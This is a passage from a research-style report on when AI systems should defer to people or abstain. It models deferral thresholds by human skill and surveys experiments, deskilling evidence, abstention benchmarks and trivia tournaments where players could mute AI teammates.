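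When people and the AI tend to make the same errors, the AI must be more accurate for the tree to help. In the recorded data, the tree was 15.9 points more accurate than people without AI when the AI was right and 17.2 points less accurate when it was wrong. If the same differences held for deferred cases, the tree would help only if the AI was right on more than about 52% of them. For the tree to beat AI advice, the AI would have to be right on about 53%.

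The tree also needed a second person on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, while the advice arrangement it outperformed used one person throughout. Some of the tree's advantage may therefore come from the extra person. To isolate the effect of hiding the AI's guess, researchers would have to compare the tree with an advice arrangement that also brings in a second person on some cases.

### Matching the help to the case

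Hiding the guess is safest when the person and the AI look at the same evidence and the AI's accuracy on the deferred cases is close to chance, as when a radiologist reads a deferred X-ray. The guess then adds little, and people may count the same evidence twice. The designer can still tell the radiologist how common the disease is among deferred cases. The fact-checking experiment gave people the equivalent figure for true statements.

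A calibrated probability is more useful when the AI has information that the person lacks, such as a blood test the doctor hasn't seen. Showing it is also worthwhile when the law or professional rules require a person to decide every case, because the AI's confident answers then help too. People need to understand the number. A probability alone seems safer than a verdict with persuasive reasons.

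Quotations or other evidence suit tasks, such as checking a factual claim, in which people spend much of their time looking for information and can recognise the right answer once they find it. Beginners are likely to benefit most, so a designer should test again whether the evidence helps as people gain experience.

The hybrid confirmation tree is worth considering when errors are serious enough to justify a second person and both the people and the AI are clearly better than chance. It performed badly at detecting fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time. A hospital could reserve its most experienced doctors for breaking ties, since the tree's accuracy rises with the skill of the tie-breaker.

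A designer who is unsure whether to show the AI's guess can run a test, giving similar people the same deferred cases with different kinds of help. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% with 80% probability takes about 1,250 independent decisions for each kind of help, and more if each person contributes many of them. The designer should split the results by whether the AI's guess was right. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing the verdict appeared to raise average accuracy slightly, but accuracy fell by a large amount on the sentences where the team most needed people to disagree with the AI.

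## How does the person's skill change the best deferral rate?

The same AI should defer to different people at different rates. A program that does best by passing half its cases to a specialist may do best by keeping nearly all of them when it works with a trainee. A simple model shows how quickly the best rate changes with skill and how much a wrong rate lowers the team's accuracy.

### A model with one number for skill

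Suppose an AI's confidence is well calibrated and takes every value between 50% and 100% equally often. The AI alone gets 75% of cases right, because that is its average confidence. It defers to a person whenever its confidence is below a threshold *t*. The person is right with probability *h*, whatever the AI's confidence.

The share of cases below the threshold is 2*t* − 1, so a threshold of 75% defers half of them. On the cases it keeps, the AI's average accuracy is halfway between *t* and 1. Putting these into the scoring formula gives

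team accuracy = (2*t* − 1) × *h* + 1 − *t*²

The AI should defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than it is, so the best confidence threshold is the person's accuracy, *h*. The best deferral rate is then 2*h* − 1, and team accuracy is *h*² − *h* + 1.

| Person's accuracy | Best deferral rate | Team accuracy | Gain over AI alone | Gain over person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 76% | 1 point | 16 points |
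| 75% | 50% | 81.25% | 6.25 points | 6.25 points |
| 90% | 80% | 91% | 16 points | 1 point |

Each extra percentage point of accuracy in the person raises the best deferral rate by two percentage points. The team's advantage over its better member is largest when the person and the AI are equally accurate. When the person is 60% accurate, the AI defers 200 of every 1,000 cases, and the team gets only ten more right than the AI would alone.

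These rates apply when there is no penalty for asking. A penalty of 0.05 per question halves the best deferral rate for the 60% person, from 20% to 10%, but only lowers it from 80% to 70% for the 90% person.

Suppose a designer sets the threshold at 90% for a specialist, and the 60% person takes over. The AI still defers 80% of cases, and the new person gets 60% of those right, which adds 48 points to team accuracy. The AI keeps the other 20% and gets 95% of them right, which adds 19. The team scores 67%, eight points below the AI alone. The opposite mistake lowers team accuracy just as much. With the threshold at 60%, the 90% person receives only a fifth of the cases, and the team scores 82%, eight points below that person alone.

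A threshold of *t* lowers team accuracy by (*t* − *h*)² compared with the best threshold, *h*. Being off by five percentage points lowers accuracy by a quarter of a point, while being off by 30 lowers it by nine points. If several people share the cases equally and must use the same threshold, the best choice is their average accuracy, and the average loss is the variance of their accuracy. That loss is less than 0.2 points for three people with accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%, and 1.5 points for three with accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90%.

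### Where the two accuracies cross

Few people are equally accurate on every case. The next table uses the same AI, but the person's accuracy changes steadily as the AI's confidence rises from 50% to 100%.

| Person's accuracy as the AI's confidence rises | Average accuracy | AI overtakes the person at | Best deferral rate | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 70% | 70% | 70% confidence | 40% | 79.0% |
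| Rises from 50% to 90% | 70% | 50% confidence | 0% | 75.0% |
| Falls from 75% to 50% | 62.5% | 67% confidence | 33% | 79.2% |

The first two people have the same average accuracy, but the AI should defer 40% of cases to the first and none to the second. The second person finds the same cases hard as the AI does and is never more accurate than the AI. The third person has the lowest average accuracy but is the best partner, because this person does best on the cases the AI handles worst.

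The best threshold is the confidence level at which the AI becomes more accurate than the person. The person's average accuracy is a good guide to that level only if they are about equally accurate on all kinds of cases. A qualifying test made up of routine cases can favor someone who does worse on the cases the AI defers, so a designer should test people on cases that leave the AI unsure.

The second pattern is common in a milder form. In the fact-checking experiment, for example, people also did better on the statements the AI was confident about. Hemmer and colleagues found something closer to the third pattern, as their participants did better on deferred photographs than on randomly chosen ones.

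### Novices and experts with the same AI

Most experiments on skill have tested advice instead of deferral. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, a website where the public helps with research on Alzheimer's disease. The volunteers watched video clips of blood vessels in the brains of mice and judged whether the blood was flowing or had stalled. They made every decision themselves, first alone and then with recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

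The researchers sorted people into three groups by their accuracy in the second of two stages without AI.

| Group | People | First stage, no AI | Second stage, no AI | Final stage, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Middle | 33 | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| High | 9 | 83% | 88% | 88% |

The low group gained the most but still scored eight points lower than the AI alone. The middle group roughly matched the AI, although 11 of the group's 33 members did worse with advice than without it. The high group still scored well above the AI.

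Sorting people by a single score can create false gains, because some low scorers were just unlucky and would have improved anyway. Luck explains little of the low group's improvement, since its members had also scored badly in the first stage. Luck may also explain why the high group appeared to gain nothing. Its members had scored 83% in the first stage, so their later 88% may have been a lucky result that they then repeated with the AI's help.

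The kind of mistake people made also mattered. The middle group was better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. Inkpen and colleagues gave some people an AI that caught 95% of the stalls but misjudged 45% of the flowing vessels. With it, the middle group's accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, apparently because people could reject many of the false alarms. The two other versions were just as accurate overall but caught fewer stalls, and they raised the group's accuracy by about four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Only eight people in the middle group used the best version, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

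The person's skill also affects which AI makes the better partner under deferral. Suppose a second AI is right 80% of the time but reports 80% confidence on every case, so its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. With the 60% person, this AI should decide every case itself, and the team scores 80%, compared with 76% with the model's AI. With the 90% person, it should defer every case, and the team scores 90%, compared with 91% with the model's AI. In this example, the model's AI is less accurate on its own but becomes the better partner once the person's accuracy passes about 72%.

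Li and Steyvers derive a more general version of this result in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025). When people are weak at the task, the team's accuracy depends mainly on the AI's accuracy. As people improve, it depends more on whether the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. They checked their formula by pairing recorded human labels for distorted photographs with 20 versions of image classifiers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the accuracy of these simulated teams, though the people did not know they had a partner.

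### Deferring to someone new

The doctors on duty at a hospital change every day, and a system trained on one doctor's answers may work badly with the next. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a router that adjusts to people it was not trained on. The router receives each new case along with a small set of the person's past answers, marked right or wrong. The researchers suggest that a radiologist could supply these answers by reading a few old scans before a shift.

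In one version, the router gives every past answer equal weight in its summary. In another, it gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, so someone with a poor record overall but a good record on cars would receive the pictures of cars.

Tailor and colleagues compared this adaptive router with one trained on the average expert. In an artificial task, the experts were right 1%, 80% or 95% of the time. The average-expert router used the same rule for all of them, so it deferred too much to the worst and too little to the best. The adaptive router deferred nothing to the worst expert and all the ambiguous cases to the best. In tests on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, the adaptive router's advantage was largest when the experts had different specialities and shrank as they became more alike. All the experts were simulated, and their errors were much simpler than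 a real doctor's.

When the adaptive router had no past answers from a person, it kept nearly 99% of cases for the AI. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, but that is true only if the AI is at least as accurate as the newcomer. In the model, never deferring to a person who is right 90% of the time would lower the team's accuracy by 16 points.

The model also gives a rough idea of how many past answers are needed to set a person's threshold. If a designer sets the threshold at a newcomer's score on *n* cases, the expected loss from chance error in that score is *h*(1 − *h*)/*n*. For a person who is right 75% of the time, this is about 0.4 points after 50 cases. If the designer uses the staff average instead, the expected loss is the variance of skill among staff. When skill has a standard deviation of five points, that loss is 0.25 points, and the newcomer's own score becomes the better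 guide only after 75 cases. When the standard deviation is 15 points, eight or nine cases are enough. A weighted average of the two estimates would do better than either.

Agarwal and colleagues found little to gain from tailoring the deferral policy to different groups of people in their fact-checking experiment. They split the first-stage participants into higher and lower halves by early accuracy, made similar splits by effort, overconfidence and understanding of the instructions, and worked out the best policy for each group. The policy that had performed best overall let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and showed people its probability on the rest. Tailoring that policy to each group raised predicted accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

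Their explanation, which the model also illustrates, is that small adjustments near the best policy hardly change accuracy. But these results were predicted, not tested in a further experiment, and the groups were not very different. With the shared policy, teams with the more accurate half would score 76.5% and those with the less accurate half 74.0%. A hospital whose staff range from first-year trainees to specialists could gain much more from adjusting the policy to skill.

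### Letting people choose what to hand over

A designer could let people decide which cases to give the AI instead of estimating their skill. This works only if people know when they are likely to be wrong. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this approach in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019, published in *Information Systems Research* in 2022). Online participants chose one of ten labels for each of 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. An image classifier labeled 77 of the photographs correctly.

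| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% | 13.2 points |
| AI alone | 77.0% | n/a |
| People choose what to hand to the AI | 74.0% | 10.1 points |
| AI chooses what to hand to people | 87.0% | 4.2 points |

When the AI chose, it deferred every photograph on which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This is the best threshold in the model. It worked well for people of very different ability, and only three of the 146 pairs scored below the AI alone. Team scores varied much less than individual scores, because a weak partner could lower the team's score only on the deferred photographs. Any threshold from 65% to 81% kept average accuracy above 84%. A perfect router would have reached 89.9%.

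The researchers simulated the human-AI teams by taking labels that people had given all 100 photographs without AI and working out which answers each team would have used. The 87% therefore doesn't include any effect of people knowing about the deferral or seeing only deferred photographs.

People who could hand photographs to the AI did not do significantly better than people working alone, and they did worse than the AI. Among photographs that at least 70% of people could label, they delegated the harder ones more often, as they should. Among photographs that fewer people could label, they delegated around 18% regardless of difficulty.

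A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether people just lacked a good delegation strategy. Participants rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which photographs to delegate, and another was advised to delegate any they rated below 4. For a third group, the software delegated those photographs automatically. Automatic delegation raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with free choice, while advice raised it by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Neither group's accuracy differed significantly from the AI's.

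Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to use the AI but could not judge their own ability. Their data also suggest that the photographs people were unsure of were probably harder than average for the AI too, so handing them over gained less than the AI's overall accuracy would imply. People in the free-choice group had some idea of when they were right. On the photographs they kept, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest level of certainty and 87% at the highest. If people were about that accurate on the photographs they kept under automatic delegation, the AI must have got fewer than 77% of the others right, because the team score was near 77%.

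The same difficulty appeared in the Michigan X-ray study, where passing cases to the AI when physicians were unsure worked less well than passing cases to physicians when the AI was unsure. Asking people how skilled they are is therefore a poor way to set a threshold, and their past answers are a better guide.

### When the AI gets better

The best deferral rate also falls when the AI improves and people's skill doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much it falls by keeping their measurements of human accuracy and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They ran the newer model on 5,000 of the statements.

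| AI | AI alone | People decide all, seeing its probability | Best deferral policy | Share left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, token probabilities | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, stated probability | 67.5% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stated probability | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, stated probability | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

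From the first row to the last, the share of statements best left to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the accuracy gain over letting the AI decide everything falls from 2.3 points to 0.4 (the table's rounded figures differ slightly). The team deferred about 20 statements to people for each extra right answer with GPT-4o, and would defer about 35 with the newer model and web search. Most of the statements still left to people are close to the threshold, where a person is barely more accurate than the AI.

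If people decided every case after seeing the AI's estimate, they would score slightly higher than the AI when it uses GPT-4o's token probabilities, but 3.4 points lower when it uses GPT-5.6 Sol and web search.

Part of the fall in deferral comes from a change in how the researchers measured the AI's confidence. They used token probabilities for GPT-4o in the original experiment but had to ask GPT-5.6 Sol for a probability. If they ask both models for a probability and neither searches the web, the share left to people falls from 33.2% with GPT-4o to 14.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gain falls from 3.2 points to 0.7.

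The estimate also assumes that people who see a 50% probability are equally accurate whichever model produced it. This may overestimate their accuracy, since a statement that leaves a stronger model unsure after a web search is probably harder for people too. People may also have fewer model errors to correct than it appears, because the answer key contains mistakes. When the researchers checked 20 of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search had supposedly got wrong, they traced 12 to a wrong or ambiguous label. If that proportion holds generally, the model's true error rate is closer to 5% than 14%.

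### Skill that changes with use

People's skill can change once they start using AI. The best-known evidence of deskilling, which means losing an ability by relying on a machine, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help detect polyps. The study period was September 2021 to March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

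The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to the medical news service HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points. In an analysis that included patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the centres introduced AI.

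A comment in a media release on Scimex, a science news site, calls this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". However, the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign centres to use AI, so other changes over those months, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could have contributed. The detection rate is also an indirect measure of skill, because it depends on how many patients have adenomas.

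The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as "a reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy. People can also improve through practice, as the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study did.

The colonoscopy AI assisted doctors during the examination, so deferral may have different effects. A radiologist who receives only deferred scans reads them without help, which could preserve skill. But the radiologist also sees fewer scans and hardly any ordinary ones, which could weaken their sense of what a normal scan looks like.

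If the person's accuracy in the model falls from 75% to 70% and the threshold stays at 75%, team accuracy drops from 81.25% to 78.75%. Lowering the threshold to 70% raises team accuracy only to 79%, recovering a tenth of the loss. It also cuts the share of cases the person sees from 50% to 40%, which could reduce their skill further if skill depends on practice. To track the person's accuracy, a designer needs to give them a random sample of the cases the AI keeps, which would also give them more practice.

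## Does an assistant that says "I don't know" leave its users more accurate?

A hospital that sets up deferral knows who will take the uncertain cases and can test those people's accuracy beforehand. The maker of a general-purpose assistant can't, because the assistant usually can't tell whether a question about mixing two drugs comes from a pharmacist or a worried parent, and no expert is on call for the questions it declines. The maker therefore doesn't know how accurate users will be on those questions, and their accuracy could be very low or very high.

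When an assistant says "I don't know" to an open-ended question, the user's chance of answering correctly can be close to zero. A volunteer who can't make out a wildlife photograph still has an even chance of guessing whether it contains an animal, but someone who doesn't know which engineer designed a bridge has almost no chance of naming them without looking it up.

An assistant may also abstain more often for some users than for others. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) gives the example of an elderly person asking a robot about an air conditioner on the wall. The robot can answer one wording of the question but should abstain on another because it is ambiguous. In the paper's user study, participants with less formal education tended to ask vaguer questions. If the same is true of chatbot users, assistants will abstain more often for those with less education, although education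 only roughly predicts how well someone would find the answer alone.

### One threshold for everyone

This example uses the AI from the model of skill in the previous section, whose calibrated confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Half its users are right 60% of the time by themselves, and the other half 90%. The AI can't tell the two groups apart, so it abstains below the same confidence threshold for both. Users accept every answer it gives and answer the remaining questions themselves.

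The best single threshold is the users' average accuracy, 75%.

| | 60% users | 90% users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Assistant always answers | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Assistant abstains below 75% confidence | 73.75% | 88.75% | 81.25% |
| Threshold tailored to each group | 76% | 91% | 83.5% |

Abstaining raises users' average accuracy by 6.25 points over always answering, but lowers weaker users' accuracy by 1.25 points. The assistant would have been right on 62.5% of the questions it declines, halfway between 50% and 75%. Users who would be right less often than that on their own would do better with its guesses. Stronger users are much more accurate than if they accepted every guess, but they would do slightly better with no assistant, because they accept its answers when its confidence is between 75% and 90%.

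The 75% threshold is also based on both groups asking equally often. People tend to ask about things they don't know, so the questions may come mostly from users with low fallback accuracy. If the 60% users asked four of every five questions, the best threshold would fall to 66%.

A user who gives up whenever the assistant abstains ends up with the right answer to only 43.75% of questions, compared with 75% if the assistant always answers. But the user also ends up with a wrong answer to fewer questions, 6.25% instead of 25%. Team accuracy counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, though users would often disagree.

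### How often assistants abstain

Most benchmarks reward guessing, because a guess might be right but an abstention can't be. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, to penalise wrong guesses. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and abstaining counts as zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It gets 79% of questions right and has a net score of 67, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Roughly 13% of its full answers are therefore wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guesses far less. When it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer only 4% of the time, and otherwise abstains or answers in part.

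Results from before October 2026 aren't comparable with these, because that month Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the test, removed questions that had become too easy and revised faulty ones. The older results still show how models trade abstentions against errors. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the old questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It got 1.8 points more of them right than Claude Fable 5, but its wrong answers rose by about as much, so its net score was the same. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 similarly abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right and more wrong answers.

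### Why these scores don't measure users' accuracy

Two models with nearly the same net score can suit very different users. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon got 50% right and, based on its reported error rate, about 7.5% wrong, leaving 42.5% unanswered or partly answered. Astra got 63% right and about 19% wrong, leaving 18% unanswered or partly answered.

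The next table shows how accurate users would be if they accepted every full answer and dealt with the other questions themselves.

| Users' fallback accuracy | With Gemini 4 Argon | With GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 63% |
| 25% | 61% | 68% |
| 50% | 71% | 72% |
| 75% | 82% | 77% |
| 90% | 88% | 79% |

Astra is the better assistant for people whose fallback accuracy is below about 53%, and Argon is better for everyone else. The ranking changes near 50% because the net score counts an abstention as zero, which is equivalent to assuming that the user then gets half of those questions right and half wrong, or leaves them all unanswered.

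The table uses the same fallback accuracy (how often people are right on questions the model declines) for both models. This simplification favours Astra, because Argon declines more questions and some of the extra ones are probably easier for people too.

The test also measures recall, while many people use assistants that can search the web. An assistant's abstention rate depends on what has been said in the conversation, too. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested openly available models on evidence that didn't settle the question. When an earlier turn written as if by the assistant confidently stated an answer, Google's Gemma abstained 32 points less often than with no such hint. When a user insisted on a claim instead, OpenAI's gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often and Qwen3.5 21 points more. Nvidia's Nemotron almost never abstained, whatever the wording.

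Part of the rise may come from how the researchers counted abstentions, since they included replies in which the model said it was unable to confirm a claim when the insistent user asked it to. Still, changes this large mean that an abstention rate measured with one fixed prompt may be far from the rate users encounter.

### Experiments with users

A direct test would randomly assign people to an assistant that always answers or one that sometimes abstains, give both groups the same questions, and score their final answers. Such experiments are hard to find. Wolczynski and colleagues compared these two kinds of AI but measured whether people accepted advice, not whether their final answers were correct. Jabbour and colleagues scored final decisions and found them slightly better under an idealised deferral rule, but their participants were clinicians, who could rely on their medical training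 when the AI deferred.

*ChatBench* (2025) could be adapted to test this with little alteration. Its participants first answer some questions alone, then answer others with the help of an unnamed chatbot. In one condition they try each of the later questions alone before using the chatbot, and in another they can use it straight away. If a chatbot that abstains were added, the answer-first condition would show how accurately each person answers alone on the questions it declined. The direct condition is closer to ordinary use, since attempting a question first may change how someone uses the chatbot. Participants would also need to be free to search elsewhere, or the experiment would measure only what they already know.

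A study of average accuracy could easily miss harm to weaker users. In the mixed-user example, a study would need about 700 independent answers with each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the average gain of 6.25 points. It would need about 19,000 answers from weaker users with each assistant to have the same chance of detecting their loss of 1.25 points.

### Trivia teams that could mute their AI

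*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how people decide when to rely on a language model. It reports on two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, played 24 matches alongside 16 AI systems. Entrants in an open competition built the systems from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much less capable than those of late 2026.

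In one type of question, the clues went from hard to easy, and any human or AI player could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned ten points, but a wrong early answer lost five and barred the whole team from answering. Teams could mute an AI teammate for the rest of a game, in effect forcing it to abstain. In one match, an AI interrupted a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's teammates immediately asked to mute it.

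Gor and colleagues estimate that muting gained points for eight of the nine teams, and that those eight gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have. The ninth, a strong team, muted its AIs too readily. But teams muted at the best moment only 9% of the time. They muted late 73% of the time, often after the AI had already lost them points, and early 18% of the time, by an average of almost ten questions out of 20. The estimates are rough because nobody can know whether a person would have answered a question that an AI interrupted and got wrong.

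In the other type of question, the human players agreed on an answer and then saw guesses from two AI teammates, each with a confidence figure and an explanation. They could keep their answer, adopt one of the guesses or come up with a new answer. Muted AIs also gave guesses, so a team could stop an AI from interrupting and still consult it.

| | Right |
|---|---|
| Human players' first answer | 42.6% |
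| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.2% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.5% |
| The humans or at least one AI | 80.5% |
| Team's final answer | 81.4% |

The teams did far better than either the humans or a typical AI. They slightly exceeded the perfect-router ceiling of 80.5%, which was possible because discussion sometimes led them to an answer nobody had started with.

On about half the questions, the players had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had. In those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time, and the answers they adopted were right 73% of the time. If the assistant had stayed silent on those questions, the players would have answered far fewer of them correctly. They gave up a correct answer for an incorrect AI one only 1.5% of the time.

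Much of this success came from having two AIs. When players revised an answer, they did so in 55% of cases because the AIs agreed. They relied on the confidence figures in only 2% of cases, and were right about half the time when they did. The figures were also nearly useless for finding the right answer when the humans and the AIs disagreed. A rule that withheld guesses below some level of stated confidence would therefore have been poor at separating right guesses from wrong ones in these disagreements, which were the cases that mattered most.

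Agreement could also mislead the players. When one AI repeated the humans' wrong answer, teams failed to adopt the other AI's right answer about 60% of the time. A person with a single chatbot is in an even weaker position, because there is no second AI to contradict it.

Several features of the tournaments favoured the teams. The question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI had different strengths. The players were experts who could discuss the guesses and see which AIs had been right as the games went on, and with practice they became much better at choosing between AIs that disagreed. No group of players had a second discussion without seeing AI guesses, so extra thought may explain some of the 39-point gain, though probably not most of it. The tournaments are good evidence that guesses can help people who know how to judge them, but much weaker evidence about lone users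 who don't.

### Asking the user a question

An assistant can also ask for help when it is uncertain. This suits cases where it is unsure what the user wants, because the user knows that best, although answering questions tries the user's patience.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a user study of this tradeoff. A participant sees a picture and writes a prompt meant to reproduce it. The assistant asks up to 15 clarifying questions, one at a time, and the participant can stop answering at any time. The assistant then writes its own description, and an image generator makes one picture from it. Participants earn a bonus for performance. Letting people stop early matters because an assistant could otherwise do well by asking more questions than people would tolerate in practice.

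Asking users for facts is riskier than asking for their preferences, because they may get the facts wrong. The assistant also has to recognise what it needs to ask, which Xu and colleagues' AI failed to do with the deception transcripts.

### The case for abstaining and the case for guessing

Abstention helps most when people can barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, as with the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Saying "I don't know" also avoids giving people a confident wrong answer, which would be a reason to stop looking.

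The argument is stronger when errors are costly. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to a user, no answer is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs *k*. For someone who would give up if the assistant abstained, an answer with probability *a* of being right is worth having only if

*a* − *k*(1 − *a*) > 0, which simplifies to *a* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. The net score in *AA-Omniscience* follows this weighting, subtracting as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might for the dose of a dangerous drug, the assistant should say "I don't know" when it is less than 90% confident.

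An assistant's guess can make users more accurate when they know little about the question themselves. If a user would be right 10% of the time alone, a guess with a 40% chance of being right is a large improvement, provided that errors aren't too harmful. If the assistant declines to answer, this user will probably be wrong anyway. A guess can also make the truth easier to find. Someone who hears that a particular engineer may have designed a bridge can check that name in a minute, which is easier than starting from nothing after hearing "I don't know."

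The two sides disagree mainly about what people do with a doubtful answer. A guess would seldom do harm if users treated it as uncertain, but if they accept whatever the assistant tells them, withholding it is safer for anyone who would then look up the answer. Hedging can also make people too distrustful. Participants in *Relying on the Unreliable* disregarded nearly every strongly hedged answer, so a guess worded that way may have much the same effect as an abstention.

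A calibrated confidence figure beside each answer would also ease the problem of mixed users, because each person could apply their own threshold. In the example, users who knew their own accuracy would reach the tailored average of 83.5%, even though the assistant treated everyone alike. Users who misjudged their own accuracy by ten points would lose only one point. They would still do better than with an assistant that abstained below 75%, because that threshold is 15 points from the ideal for both groups and lowers each group's accuracy by 2.25 points.

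The single threshold is better when users misjudge their own accuracy by more than 15 points. A user who is right 60% of the time but believes it is 80% would reject too many good answers and be right 72% of the time, compared with 73.75% if the assistant chose for them. Errors of that size are plausible, given how poorly people in Fügener and colleagues' experiments judged which photographs to hand over.
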